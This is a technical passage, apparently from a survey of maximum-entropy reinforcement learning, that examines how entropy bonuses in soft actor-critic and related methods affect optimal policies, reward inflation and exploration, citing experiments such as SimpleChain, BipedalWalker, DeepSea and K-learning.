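One experiment compared several methods in a grid with rewards of 5, 50 and 200, where the larger rewards were farther from the start. A method with a fixed temperature and a fixed uniform reference policy never found the best policy at any temperature tested. Methods with a penalty on change or a falling temperature sometimes found it at intermediate settings. The agents were also learning the dynamics, so differences in exploration may have contributed to these results.

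### Removing the bonus

Eysenbach and Levine object that a smoother landscape doesn't explain why solving the "wrong but smooth problem" should solve the original one. The bound on lost reward meets this objection only when α is small, but a small bonus also smooths the landscape less. Annealing the temperature meets it better, because training starts with a smooth problem and ends with the original one. In Ahmed and colleagues' grid, the failures disappeared when the temperature was annealed.

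The theory of annealing is less complete than the theory of fixed bonuses. For a single decision, Mei and colleagues prove that an algorithm can use entropy until the best action is the most probable, then switch it off. The error then falls as 1/t again, but an unlucky start no longer slows it down. Their bound on the length of the first stage grows as exp(1/α), which is about 22,000 at α = 0.1 and 10⁴³ at α = 0.01. They have only partial results for reducing the entropy bonus gradually. Their proof of the exponential rate requires every action to keep some minimum probability, and a policy that approaches the ordinary optimum can't meet that condition.

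The two-stage argument also assumes that the best action is the most probable one at every temperature. This holds for a single decision, but in the one-or-ten example the maximum-entropy policy is more likely to go right, the wrong direction, whenever α exceeds 0.87. If the bonus were switched off at such a temperature, the algorithm would have to start climbing from that policy.

One can tell whether entropy is a temporary aid or part of the goal by checking whether the designer removes it by the end of training. A penalty on change needs no such removal, because it falls to zero when the changes stop. Adamczyk and colleagues treat entropy as a temporary aid when they lower the temperature towards zero. Hussing and colleagues remove it only partly. They prove that when two runs share a temperature based on their disagreement, the disagreement fades, but the minimum temperature α_min leaves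 an error of up to γ α_min ln |A| / (1 − γ) in the Q-values. This bound is 1.37 for α_min = 0.01, four actions and γ = 0.99.

Soft actor-critic with a fixed temperature keeps the entropy bonus throughout training, so entropy remains part of the objective even when users care only about reward. Using the mean action at evaluation doesn't undo the bonus's effect on the Q-values, just as sharpening the finished policy in the fork example didn't make the agent go left.

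## When the entropy term changes which behaviour is best

An entropy bonus that stays in the objective competes with the task whenever the two favour different behaviour. At the fork, it can make the room with no reward the more likely choice. In *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) looked for this conflict in standard control tasks and found that much depends on where the entropy appears in the algorithm.

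### Entropy cost and entropy reward

Soft actor-critic includes the policy's entropy at the current state in the actor's update and its entropy at every later step in the critic's Q-values. Yu and colleagues call the first an entropy cost and the second an entropy reward.

An entropy cost makes the agent spread its choices in its current state without adding to the value of reaching that state. An entropy reward also adds to that value, so the agent seeks states where it can act randomly later. At the fork with α = 1, an agent with only an entropy cost goes right 11.9% of the time. Adding the entropy reward raises this to 57.5% and lowers average reward from 1.76 to 0.85.

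An agent with only an entropy cost still accounts for its own randomness, because its critic averages over the random actions it will take. A state where a slip would lose a lot of reward therefore has a low value. An entropy reward partly offsets the loss from those slips.

### Episodes that never end

Yu and colleagues built a small task, SimpleChain, in which the entropy reward defeats the purpose of the task. The agent starts at the left end of a row of five positions. It receives a reward of −0.05 for each step until it reaches the right end, where the episode finishes. Each action is a number between −1 and 1. Actions of 0.8 or more move the agent right, and all others move it left.

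Without the entropy term, the best policy goes straight to the right end. But a uniform choice of action has entropy ln 2, or 0.69, which at α = 0.2 adds about 0.14 to the reward at each step. After the step penalty of 0.05, the agent gains 0.09 for every step it spends in the chain. It can avoid ever finishing by choosing uniformly among the actions that move left. Its entropy is then ln 1.8, and it still gains 0.07 per step, or about 6.8 in total with γ = 0.99. To move right reliably, it has to choose from a range only 0.2 wide, with an entropy of −1.61, which reduces the reward by another 0.32 at each step. An agent that heads straight for the right end therefore scores below −1.

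In nine training runs with α fixed at 0.2, soft actor-critic made hardly any progress towards the end of the chain. When α was adjusted automatically, the agent did learn to finish, but only after α had fallen far enough for the entropy reward to drop below 0.05 per step. Before that, its value estimates rose far above any return the task could give. The experiments cut episodes off after 50 steps, but this didn't remove the incentive to put off finishing, because the critic still includes the value of the steps that would have followed the cutoff.

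The problem comes from the average size of the entropy reward, which acts like a constant. If every step pays an extra c, an episode of T steps gains

c × (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

When T is the same for every policy, or the task never ends, this amount doesn't depend on the policy, so it doesn't affect which one is best. When the agent can influence T, a positive c favours long episodes and a negative c favours short ones. Yu and colleagues call this effect reward inflation. It arises because the program sets all value after the end of an episode to zero, including the entropy bonus. A final reward of c/(1 − γ) on finishing would cancel the effect exactly. Schulman and colleagues had suspected that a constant of this kind explained the apparent benefit of entropy in their Atari experiment.

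To check the explanation, Yu and colleagues changed the chain so that reaching the right end no longer finished the episode. Soft actor-critic then learned to go there and stay, and performed as well as the versions without inflation. Its value estimates still fluctuated with the entropy reward, but this did no harm in this simple task.

With continuous actions, the effect can also reverse, because entropy can be negative. If the allowed range of actions is narrow, even a uniform policy has negative entropy, so the entropy term slightly reduces the agent's reward at every step. The agent may then end an episode early in a task where it ought to stay alive. The sign can also change during training. A robot with six action dimensions, each from −1 to 1, has an entropy of 4.16 when it acts uniformly at random and −6 when it meets the usual entropy target. At α = 0.2, the entropy reward would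 fall from +0.83 per step to −1.2, so the robot would at first gain by prolonging its episodes and later by cutting them short.

### The robot that did the splits

A similar failure appeared in BipedalWalker, a standard task in which a two-legged robot can earn 300 points by walking to a distant goal. It loses 100 points if it falls, which also ends the episode. Yu and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on this task with an automatic temperature that started at 1. After about a million steps of training, most episodes reached the 1,600-step time limit, but instead of walking, the robot had learned to do the splits and stay in that position, where it couldn't fall and could keep collecting entropy rewards.

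Those rewards faded at about 1.2 million steps as the temperature fell. At two million steps they were very small, yet the robot was still doing the splits, and it took a long time to recover. Robots trained with no entropy reward, or with a corrected one, soon stopped such behaviour, even though they had the same penalty for falling, which also favours a safe posture. Lowering the temperature during training therefore doesn't always undo the effects of a high one. By the time the objective is nearly the ordinary one, the agent may have settled into a poor policy and no longer act randomly enough to leave it.

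### Removing the entropy reward

Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. SACLite removes the entropy reward from the critic but keeps the entropy cost in the actor. SACZero keeps both but subtracts a running average from the entropy reward, which removes the inflation. They compared both methods with standard soft actor-critic on 26 tasks, keeping the other settings the same within each task. The temperature started at 1 and adjusted automatically.

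| Tasks | Can the agent end an episode? | Standard soft actor-critic compared with SACLite |
|---|---|---|
| Four robot-arm tasks | No | Much worse at pushing a box and at picking one up |
| Two bipedal walkers, a lunar lander and a racing car | Yes | Less consistent, and more dependent on the starting temperature |
| Four running or hopping robots | Yes, in three | About equal |
| Eight tasks from the DeepMind control suite | No | Much worse on three, about equal on five |
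| Six navigation tasks with a safety limit | No | Slower to learn on four; low success and too many violations on two |

Reward inflation can't explain the failures in tasks that never end. Yu and colleagues offer two other explanations. The first is that the average entropy reward changes as the temperature adjusts, so the critic has to keep relearning the overall level of its values. With γ = 0.98, as in the robot-arm tasks, a change of 0.1 in the average reward per step eventually shifts every Q-value by 5. The second is that some states allow more entropy than others, which draws the agent away from the task, as at the fork.

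SACZero helps separate the two because it removes the moving average but keeps the differences between states. It did about as well as SACLite at pushing a box and on the safety tasks, which suggests that the moving average was the cause there. It fell between SACLite and the standard algorithm at picking up a box, and did no better than the standard algorithm on the DeepMind tasks, which suggests that the differences between states mattered in those cases.

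A starting temperature of 1 is high for some of these tasks, which makes the entropy reward more likely to do harm. Starting at 0.1 helped standard soft actor-critic on BipedalWalker and the lunar lander, but not on the box-pushing task. The lower temperature also made SACLite worse on the harder walking task, which needed a lot of early exploration. With only an entropy cost, the designer can start at a high temperature without changing the value of later states.

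Yu and colleagues say they aren't arguing that the maximum-entropy objective is unnecessary. They couldn't test every kind of control task, and they have no theoretical explanation for why the entropy cost provides most of the benefit. They recommend removing the entropy reward, or subtracting its average if a task needs it.

Later work on video games supports the distinction. Soft actor-critic does poorly on Atari games, where actions are discrete. In *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025) traced most of the problem to entropy in the critic. They removed it, kept the actor's entropy term and the automatic temperature, and tested the modified algorithm on 20 games, with five runs each. It scored 0.92, where 1 is human performance, compared with 0.78 for a standard deep Q-learning program, 0.68 for PPO and much less for the unmodified algorithm.

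Entropy in the critic hurt performance when it was combined with the automatic temperature. When Asad and colleagues instead tuned a fixed temperature for each game, the algorithm performed well with or without entropy in the critic. It also needed the entropy term in the policy update, and its score fell to about zero when they removed both uses of entropy. A related method with no entropy term scored 1.12, but it limited how far each update could change the policy and made ten times as many policy updates as the usual procedure.

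### A task that needs precision

Subtracting an average can't help when the entropy reward makes the wrong state look better. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, study tasks in which success requires a narrow range of actions, while failure leads to states where any action will do. Their simplest example has three states in which the agent acts, and each action is a number between −1 and 1:

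- At the start, a negative action leads to the good state and any other action leads to the bad state.
- In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 end the episode with a reward of 1. All others end it with −20.
- In the bad state, every action ends the episode with −1.

An agent that maximises reward goes to the good state, chooses an action near zero and receives 1. But with α = 1, the soft value of the good state is the logarithm of 0.2 × e, because only a range 0.2 wide has a worthwhile reward. The soft value of the bad state is the logarithm of 2 × e⁻¹, because the whole range is available. After discounting with γ = 0.99, the Q-values at the start are −0.603 for the good state and −0.304 for the bad one, so the maximum-entropy agent is more likely to choose the bad state.

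This is the one-or-ten example with continuous actions. The good state is worth 2 more than the bad one, but the bad state has a range of acceptable actions ten times as wide. Without discounting, the exact maximum-entropy policy chooses the bad state 57.5% of the time, and the preference reverses at a temperature of 0.87, as before.

A Gaussian policy makes the error larger. The exact policy chooses the good state more than 40% of the time, but a Gaussian has a single peak, so it has to put most of its probability on one side. When Zhang and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on this task, its policy in the starting state converged to the middle of the range that leads to the bad state, and almost every episode ended with −1. PPO, trained without an entropy bonus, learned to choose the good state. More training wouldn't have helped soft actor-critic, because it had already learned what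 its objective favours. A second critic, trained at the same time but without entropy in its targets, correctly gave the good state the higher value.

### Making any policy optimal

Zhang and colleagues generalise the example into a theorem. Suppose someone wants to control what a maximum-entropy agent does in state s without changing the best ordinary policy. Between s and each state s′ that can follow it, they insert a new state with two ranges of actions. Actions in the first range lead on to s′. Actions in the second end the episode with a reward of the designer's choice. If the ranges have widths w₁ and w₂ and Q-values Q₁ and Q₂, the soft value of the inserted state is

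V = α ln( w₁ exp(Q₁/α) + w₂ exp(Q₂/α) )

The designer can give V any value by adjusting the widths and the final reward. The agent's policy at s is a softmax over Q-values that depend on these inserted states. The designer can make the agent follow a chosen policy π at s by setting the values so that each Q(s, a) equals α ln π(a | s) plus a constant.

An ordinary agent still takes an action that leads to s′ in each inserted state, provided that ending the episode yields less. Those actions also give a reward of (1 − γ)V(s′), which makes up for the discounting from the extra step. If the designer repeats the construction in every state, the maximum-entropy policy has the return of the worst policy in the original problem, while the best ordinary policy keeps its original return.

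The construction needs actions that lead to different next states, because a softmax always gives equal probability to two actions with the same reward and the same consequences. It also lets the designer choose the widths after seeing α. For a fixed set of actions, the previous section's bound on lost reward still applies, so a small enough temperature keeps the loss small. The theorem shows that no temperature is safe in every environment, but it doesn't show how often such traps occur in practice.

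### Vehicles, quadrotors and walking robots

To look for traps in more realistic tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared soft actor-critic with PPO on six simulated control problems, with five runs each. PPO did better on three: steering a fast wheeled vehicle along a curved path, flying a quadrotor with separate control of its four rotors, and making a small four-legged robot walk. Soft actor-critic could fly the quadrotor in a simplified model where it controlled only thrust and pitch, but it always failed with the realistic model.

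They examined one moment when the vehicle was about to leave its path. The critic with entropy gave its highest values to an action that took the vehicle further off course, towards states where the policy was very random. A critic trained without entropy on the same experience gave high values only to a small range of actions, which braked and steered the vehicle back. PPO had also learned to brake and steer back. The stored experience was therefore enough to identify the better action, and a lack of exploration can't be the whole explanation.

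Comparing soft actor-critic with PPO doesn't isolate entropy, because the algorithms differ in many other ways. A more direct test is SAC-AdaEnt, a modified soft actor-critic that trains both critics and compares their values for several sampled actions in each state. Where the two sets of values differ too much, the actor uses the critic without entropy. In those states, the algorithm keeps the entropy cost and drops the entropy reward, as SACLite does everywhere. The table gives average returns and standard deviations:

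| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| Soft actor-critic, automatic α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The modification nearly halved the quadrotor's losses. The vehicle's average also improved, but its results varied so much that the size of the gain is uncertain. The same switch between critics improved soft Q-learning on both tasks, although its results remained poor. Adjusting the temperature automatically helped soft actor-critic on the vehicle but hurt it on the quadrotor, and didn't bring it up to PPO's level on any of the three difficult tasks. A single temperature can't be low in states where the vehicle needs precision and high in the others.

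Soft actor-critic did better than PPO on the other three problems: hopping, balancing a two-link arm and getting round a wall. In the hopping task, the critic with entropy gave leaning forward a higher value than a stable pose. Leaning forward looked worse at that stage of training but later led to faster hopping, so the distortion that ruined the quadrotor's flight helped here. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the environment, and they don't claim that maximum-entropy methods are unsuitable for control. They don't propose SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, because comparing the two critics reliably would be unrealistic with many action dimensions.

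### Lower and adaptive temperatures

Within a single state, the Q-value of a clearly better action can dominate the entropy term, which is why the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns against thinking of soft actor-critic as designed to stay random permanently. But the Q-values also include the entropy of later steps, so the worse action can have the higher Q-value, as in the example with the good and bad states.

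A lower temperature is a better defence. In that example, an agent with α = 0.2 would choose the good state more than 99.9% of the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that changing the rewards can always restore the trap, but the agent then loses less reward by falling into it. If the good state gives a reward of 1, the agent prefers the bad state only when the bad state's reward exceeds 1 − 2.30α. At α = 0.2 this threshold is 0.54, so the agent would lose less than half a unit of reward. The conflict disappears from the objective if the temperature falls to zero, and *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a method that provably converges in this limit for general decision processes.

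In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained humanoid robots with a low starting temperature, α = 0.001, because a high one sometimes made training unstable. They then adjusted the temperature automatically, which worked consistently better than any fixed value they tried. On a single graphics card, their version of soft actor-critic learned within 15 minutes to walk over rough ground while being pushed, much faster than PPO. It also slightly outperformed a deterministic method with added noise in several walking tasks.

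For walking, they found that a target entropy of 0 worked best. This target also limits reward inflation, because the entropy reward averages αH̄ per step when the policy's average entropy equals its target H̄. A target of 0 therefore makes that average zero at every temperature α. SACZero also makes the average zero, but by subtraction. Neither method removes the differences in entropy reward between states, which mislead the agent in the example with the good and bad states.

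Another defence is to spread the randomness unevenly across the action. *FastDSAC* gives each joint of a humanoid a learned weight that multiplies the standard deviation of its action. The weights always average 1, so the policy can make one joint more precise only by giving others more weight. Joints that need precision can become almost deterministic while the rest supply most of the entropy. On two difficult tasks, playing basketball and keeping balance, the method's returns were 1.8 and 3.5 times those of a strong deterministic method. This helps when only some joints need precision, so it would help less with the quadrotor, where all four rotors matter at once.

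Poor results from soft actor-critic can also have causes unrelated to entropy. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, studied why it had performed worse than PPO when training legged robots in thousands of parallel simulations. They found three problems: the allowed range of actions didn't match what the joints could do, the critic treated reaching the time limit like a fall, and information about rewards spread too slowly through the value estimates. They corrected all three, started with little random noise and a temperature of 0.001, and kept the entropy reward in the critic. The modified algorithm matched PPO on five four-legged robots and beat it on two humanoids, using reward functions that other researchers had designed for PPO.

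Algorithms with an entropy reward can also do well on standard benchmarks. Kleuker and colleagues chose settings on six continuous-control tasks and applied them to a seventh. Their best variant of soft actor-critic, which keeps the entropy reward, retained about three quarters of its best performance on average, while PPO lost more than half. However, Sabatini and colleagues found that soft actor-critic's results varied more between runs than PPO's. They attribute the gains on humanoids to better exploration, but consider it an open question when entropy-driven exploration helps and when it hurts.

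## Entropy as a method of exploration

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to try actions to learn their effects, and many papers justify the entropy bonus as a way to encourage this exploration. *Bidirectional Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) says the entropy term encourages policies to "maintain stochasticity and explore more effectively". *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving* (2026) equates higher entropy with more exploration. If this justification is right, an agent with the bonus should quickly learn what it needs to know.

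*Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) uses a biased coin to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Tossing the coin many times reduces uncertainty about its probability of landing heads, but the result of the next toss remains uncertain. Exploration can reduce only the first kind, called epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge.

The entropy of a policy measures the randomness that the agent adds to its own choices. Suppose an agent has tried one action a thousand times and another once, and estimates that each is worth 0.5. A softmax policy takes each half the time, although another try of the familiar action would teach the agent almost nothing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls this undirected exploration. Directed exploration guides the agent towards uncertain or informative states, and *Distributional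 Active Inference* (2026) describes it as essential when rewards are rare or the environment changes.

### One unknown action

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, show how much the difference matters in a problem where an agent repeatedly chooses among N actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either always +2 or always −2, and the agent considers the two cases equally likely. The remaining actions give slightly less than 1. The agent knows all of this, so it could learn which case is true by trying action 2 once.

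They measure each learner by its regret, the total reward it loses compared with always taking the best action:

| Learner | Expected regret |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 1.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 2 |
| K-learning | At most 2.2 |
| Soft Q-learning | Grows with N |

The Bayes-optimal learner plans for how each result would change its later choices. If it has more than three choices to make, it starts with action 2. If action 2 gives a reward of −2, the learner has lost 3 compared with action 1 and never takes action 2 again. If action 2 gives a reward of +2, the learner has lost nothing, so its average loss is 1.5. In larger problems, this planning is impractical because the number of possible futures grows exponentially.

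Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, draws one possible environment at random from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if it were true. Here the agent takes action 2 with probability ½ until it has tried it once. If action 2 is good, the agent first takes action 1 once on average, which loses 1 unit of reward. If action 2 is bad, the agent loses 3 units by trying it once. The average loss is 2.

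Soft Q-learning uses the expected reward of action 2, which is 0. Ignoring the small difference between action 1 and the others, it takes on average

1 + (N − 1) exp(1/α)

choices to try action 2 for the first time. With α = 1, that is about 25 choices when N = 10 and 270 when N = 100. Lowering α to 0.2 raises the figure for N = 10 to about 1,300. A very high temperature reduces it to N, but the agent is then choosing almost at random, and at a fixed temperature it continues to do so after it knows which action is best. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe the growth as linear in N at the best setting and typically exponential at lower temperatures. In this formula, the exponential growth is in 1/α, and at any fixed temperature the wait is linear in N.

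### What the "posterior" leaves out

Their diagnosis is that the posterior over optimality in control as inference is not the agent's probability that an action is optimal. The two differ sharply in this problem. With N = 10 and α = 1, they are:

| Action | Probability of being the best action | Probability under the soft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 50% | 10.7% |
| Action 2 | 50% | 3.9% |
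| The other eight together | 0% | 85.4% |

The soft policy mostly takes actions already known to be suboptimal, because it weights each action by its expected reward, regardless of how uncertain that reward is. The policy would be the same if action 2 were certain to give a reward of 0.

The inference is correct within its own model. Levine's derivation starts from given rewards and dynamics, so there is nothing left to learn, and its probabilities describe which actions go with high reward. The error is using those probabilities to guide exploration in an unknown environment. Eysenbach and Levine mention that one can view maximum-entropy reinforcement learning as Thompson sampling with the exponentiated return as its belief. That describes how the agent samples, but Thompson sampling explores well because its belief comes from the data the agent has collected.

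### DeepSea and bsuite

DeepSea tests whether an agent can explore over many steps. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right. Each move right gives a small negative reward, and the only positive reward is in the bottom right corner. To reach it, the agent has to move right at every step, which a uniformly random agent does about once in 2^N episodes, or about once in a million for N = 20.

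O'Donoghue and colleagues gave soft Q-learning, Thompson sampling and K-learning the same prior beliefs and used exact planning for each. Thompson sampling and K-learning scaled well to larger grids, but soft Q-learning did not. In the later published version of his paper, O'Donoghue found that soft Q-learning failed to solve grids deeper than 14 within 100,000 episodes. On a grid of depth 50, soft Q-learning had not got halfway across after 1,000 episodes, while K-learning was consistently collecting the reward by then.

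The results were similar with neural networks on bsuite, a collection of small tasks that each test a particular ability. Soft Q-learning did markedly worse than Thompson sampling and K-learning on exploration tasks. It also did worse on some basic tasks, which O'Donoghue and colleagues attribute to a temperature tuned for DeepSea that caused too many random actions elsewhere. The neural-network comparison is less controlled than the exact one, because Thompson sampling and K-learning used ensembles of networks to estimate uncertainty.

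### K-learning

K-learning keeps the softmax policy and the soft value, but adds uncertainty to the values. It scores an action by

α ln E[ exp(Q/α) ]

where the average is over the agent's beliefs about Q, the action's value under the best policy. Exact inference applied the same formula to random outcomes, which made it treat gambles as if they would pay off. Optimism about luck is harmful because the next toss is as uncertain as the last. Optimism about something unknown leads the agent to try it, and the result corrects the mistake.

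In the problem with one unknown action, the formula raises the score of action 2 from 0 to 1.32 at α = 1, above action 1's reward of 1. Lowering the temperature now helps exploration. With N = 10 and α = 0.2, K-learning has an 89% chance of choosing action 2 each time until it has tried that action once, while soft Q-learning has a 0.07% chance.

In longer problems, this score is too hard to compute exactly, so K-learning replaces it with an upper bound, the K-value. Before each episode, the algorithm does the following:

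1. It updates its beliefs about the rewards and the dynamics.
2. It sets the temperature α for the episode.
3. It computes the K-values, working backwards from the last step.
4. It acts throughout the episode by a softmax of K/α.

The equation for the K-values is

K(s, a) = E[r(s, a)] + (σ² + m²) / (2αn) + E[ α ln Σ exp( K(s′, a′) / α ) ]

Here n is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s at that step (or 1 if it never has), m is the number of steps left afterwards, and σ measures the noise in the rewards. Without the middle term, this is the soft Bellman equation with estimated rewards and dynamics. The middle term is a bonus for unfamiliar actions. It also raises the value of earlier states, so an agent at the top of DeepSea has a reason to head for a corner it has never visited.

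A high temperature reduces reward by making actions more random, while a low temperature increases exploration by making the bonuses larger. O'Donoghue balances these effects with a temperature proportional to √((1 + ln t)/t) in episode t, which falls by a factor of about seven between episodes 100 and 10,000. Alternatively, the algorithm can solve a convex optimisation problem to find the temperature that gives the tightest upper bound on the best achievable value. This second method did slightly better in DeepSea.

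With either method, the expected regret after T steps is at most proportional to

L^1.5 × √(S A T)

apart from logarithmic factors, where L is the length of an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Four times as much experience therefore doubles the bound on total regret and halves the average loss per step. The bound matches the best known one for Thompson sampling, and no algorithm can improve on it by more than a factor of √L, again ignoring logarithms. It assumes that the agent's prior is correct, with independent beliefs about each reward and transition. Soft Q-learning has no such guarantee, since it has a fixed temperature and no bonus.

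### The probability of visiting a state and action under the best policy

K-learning uses one temperature for the whole environment. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) derives a more selective method from a definition of "optimal" that applies when the agent doesn't know the environment. It defines the probability that an action is optimal in a state as the probability, given the agent's beliefs, that the best policy would reach that state and take that action there.

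Including the state matters. Suppose an agent can move along a chain of L states with a tiny penalty per step, or leave at any point and receive nothing. The last state gives a reward of either +1 or −1, with equal probability. In every state, moving on has a ½ probability of being the best action. An agent that independently chooses to move on with that probability at each step needs about 2^(L−1) episodes to reach the end, or about half a million for L = 20. But the best plan must be either to leave immediately or to go all the way, so once the agent has taken a step, the only plan consistent with that step is to continue. An agent that follows this rule needs two episodes on average, as does Thompson sampling, which keeps the same sampled environment for a whole episode.

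Tarbouriech and colleagues list soft Q-learning among the methods that need exponentially many episodes on this chain. That assumes an agent can collect as much entropy after leaving the chain as it could by staying. If leaving ended the episode, there would be L possible trajectories with nearly equal weight, and the maximum-entropy policy would reach the end about once in L episodes. It would explore the chain only because the chain offers more choices, and would do the same if it already knew the last state's reward.

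The exact probabilities are usually too hard to compute, so their algorithm, VAPOR, approximates them. Let λ(s, a) be the probability that a policy visits state s and takes action a at a given step, and let σ(s, a) measure the agent's uncertainty about the reward there. VAPOR finds the policy that maximises

Σ λ(s, a) × [ E[r(s, a)] + σ(s, a) √(−2 ln λ(s, a)) ]

For a state and action with λ = 0.1, the second term in the brackets is 2.15 when σ = 1, 0.21 when σ = 0.1, and zero when the agent is certain. Half of it is a bonus for uncertainty, as in K-learning, and half comes from entropy. Each state and action has its own temperature, σ/√(−2 ln λ). The entropy covers both the states the agent visits and the actions it chooses. When the dynamics are also unknown, the algorithm treats uncertainty about them as extra uncertainty about the rewards.

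VAPOR's regret bound is equivalent to K-learning's, and VAPOR approximately reduces to K-learning when all its temperatures are forced to be equal. In DeepSea, VAPOR learned faster than both K-learning and Thompson sampling as the grid grew. The full optimisation becomes too large for complex environments, so Tarbouriech and colleagues also tested a simpler version, VAPOR-lite, on 57 Atari games. VAPOR-lite uses disagreement between reward-predicting networks to set both an exploration bonus and the weight on each action's entropy. It needed about half as many frames to match the peak performance of the same agent without an entropy bonus, and about two thirds as many to match the peak of the agent with a fixed entropy bonus. Ordinary entropy seems to have helped in these games, but less than entropy weighted by uncertainty.

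### Uncertainty elsewhere in the model

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, add a second yes/no variable to the inference model. Alongside optimality, each step has an "uncertainty" variable, whose probability P_U rises with the agent's ignorance of that state and action. A lower bound on the log-probability of optimality then gives the reward

(1 − P_U) × estimated reward + P_U × uncertainty

If the estimated reward is 0.8 and, after n visits, the uncertainty is 10/√n and P_U is 1/√n, the combined reward is 10 after one visit, 2.9 after four and 0.82 after a hundred. EUBRL gives less weight to unreliable estimates, whereas a standard exploration bonus would add uncertainty to the full estimate, even when that estimate comes from a single visit.

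The algorithm then plans with an ordinary maximum, so its policy is deterministic and there is no entropy bonus. It still explores efficiently. Ma and Lee prove that, for a broad class of priors, its regret over long runs is close to the theoretical minimum. On Loop, a standard test in which the agent must find the better of two circuits, it collected an average total reward of 395 in 1,000 steps, compared with 377 for Thompson sampling and 233 for planning on average beliefs with no bonus. A version with a more exploratory prior solved a DeepSea variant with random rewards and transitions in every run.

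Directed exploration can fail when the agent is confidently wrong. Ma and Lee construct a choice between two actions in which an agent with a bad prior will, with high probability, keep taking the worse one indefinitely. A softmax policy at a fixed temperature would eventually try the other action, because it gives every action a nonzero probability. Such undirected exploration is slow, but it doesn't depend on the agent estimating its own uncertainty correctly.

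*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) infers a whole policy instead of individual actions, and weights each deterministic policy by exp(expected return). In the one-or-ten example, ten of the twenty deterministic policies go left and ten go right, so the probability of going right is 1/(1 + e²), or 11.9%, compared with 57.5% under the maximum-entropy policy. The larger room has no advantage, because every policy specifies an action for that room whether or not it goes there. Averaging the return over chance before taking the exponential also removes the optimism about luck.

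The two approaches also differ when an agent can return to the same state. In one of Tolpin's examples, one action ends the episode with a reward of 1, and the other gives no reward and has a 50% chance of returning the agent to the same choice. Inference over policies takes the rewarding action 73% of the time. The maximum-entropy policy takes it only 55% of the time, because its objective rewards the extra random choice that returning allows.

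This removes some side effects of the entropy bonus, but it doesn't solve the exploration problem. Tolpin assumes that the environment model is fixed and interprets the spread over policies as uncertainty about preferences. That spread narrows with larger rewards but not with more experience. For a single choice, the method gives the same probabilities as the maximum-entropy policy, so with N = 10 and α = 1 it would also take the unknown action only 3.9% of the time.

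### Where random exploration is enough

O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that maximum-entropy methods can do extremely well when exploration isn't the bottleneck. These methods are also easy to implement and work well with neural networks, whereas extending K-learning to large problems was still an open question in 2020. An agent can learn from random actions, without knowing where its knowledge is weakest, if small variations in behaviour noticeably change the reward. Soft actor-critic did poorly on the four-legged Ant when its temperature was too low, which supports this limited claim about exploration.

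Eysenbach and Levine point out that standard reinforcement learning can produce random policies even without entropy in the objective. They find it more troubling that many papers train a random policy and then evaluate a deterministic version of it, which suggests the designers didn't want to optimise the random policy.

Even if the agent stops acting randomly once it has learned, its Q-values still count future entropy as reward. K-learning avoids this problem because its temperature falls as the agent learns. In the problem with one unknown action, the best temperature drops to zero as soon as the agent has tried that action, and the agent then always takes the better action.

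## Entropy as protection against changed rewards and dynamics

If the rewards and dynamics are exactly what the designer specified, acting randomly only reduces reward. If they might differ, the randomness may be worth the lost reward. In 2019 Eysenbach and Levine found two problems for which the maximum-entropy policy is the best solution, rather than an aid to learning. One is guessing a hidden task, and the other is playing against an adversary who changes the rewards.

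### A hidden task

Suppose someone picks a target trajectory at random from a distribution p. The agent knows p but not the target, and it follows the same policy in every episode until one of its trajectories matches. If the policy produces the target with probability π(τ), the agent needs 1/π(τ) tries on average, just as it takes six rolls on average to get a six. Averaging over the possible targets gives

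expected tries = Σ p(τ) / π(τ)

Moving a little probability onto trajectory τ lowers this sum at the rate p(τ)/π(τ)². Under the best policy the rate is the same for every trajectory, since otherwise moving probability from one to another would help. The best policy is therefore

π(τ) = √p(τ) / Σ √p(τ′)

With two possible targets of probability 0.8 and 0.2, the square roots are 0.894 and 0.447, so the agent should try the first two thirds of the time:

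| Probability of trying the first target | Expected tries |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite |
| 0.8 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 1.8 |
| 1/2 | 2 |

Matching the probabilities, as many animals and people do, is no better here than tossing a coin.

A maximum-entropy agent with α = 1 weights each trajectory by exp(total reward), so a total reward of ½ ln p(τ) gives exactly the square-root policy. In the example, the rewards are −0.11 and −0.80. An agent with the ordinary objective would always try the first target, and one time in five it would never finish.

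Conversely, a maximum-entropy agent with α = 1 acts as if each trajectory's chance of being the target were proportional to exp(2 × total reward). In the one-or-ten example, that means an 84.5% chance for the left trajectory and 1.5% for each of the ten on the right. Under those beliefs, the best policy goes right 57.5% of the time and takes 4.7 tries on average to hit the target. It goes right that often because each try there tests only one of the ten actions.

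Under this interpretation, a reward of 2 indicates how likely the left trajectory is to be the target, and success is worth the same whichever trajectory is the target. The agent also can't remember what it has tried. With a memory, it could try the first target once and then the second, which takes only 1.2 tries on average. Eysenbach and Levine call the lack of memory an "admittedly strong" assumption. One of their examples is a doctor who tries treatments until the patient recovers, but a doctor would normally remember which treatments had failed.

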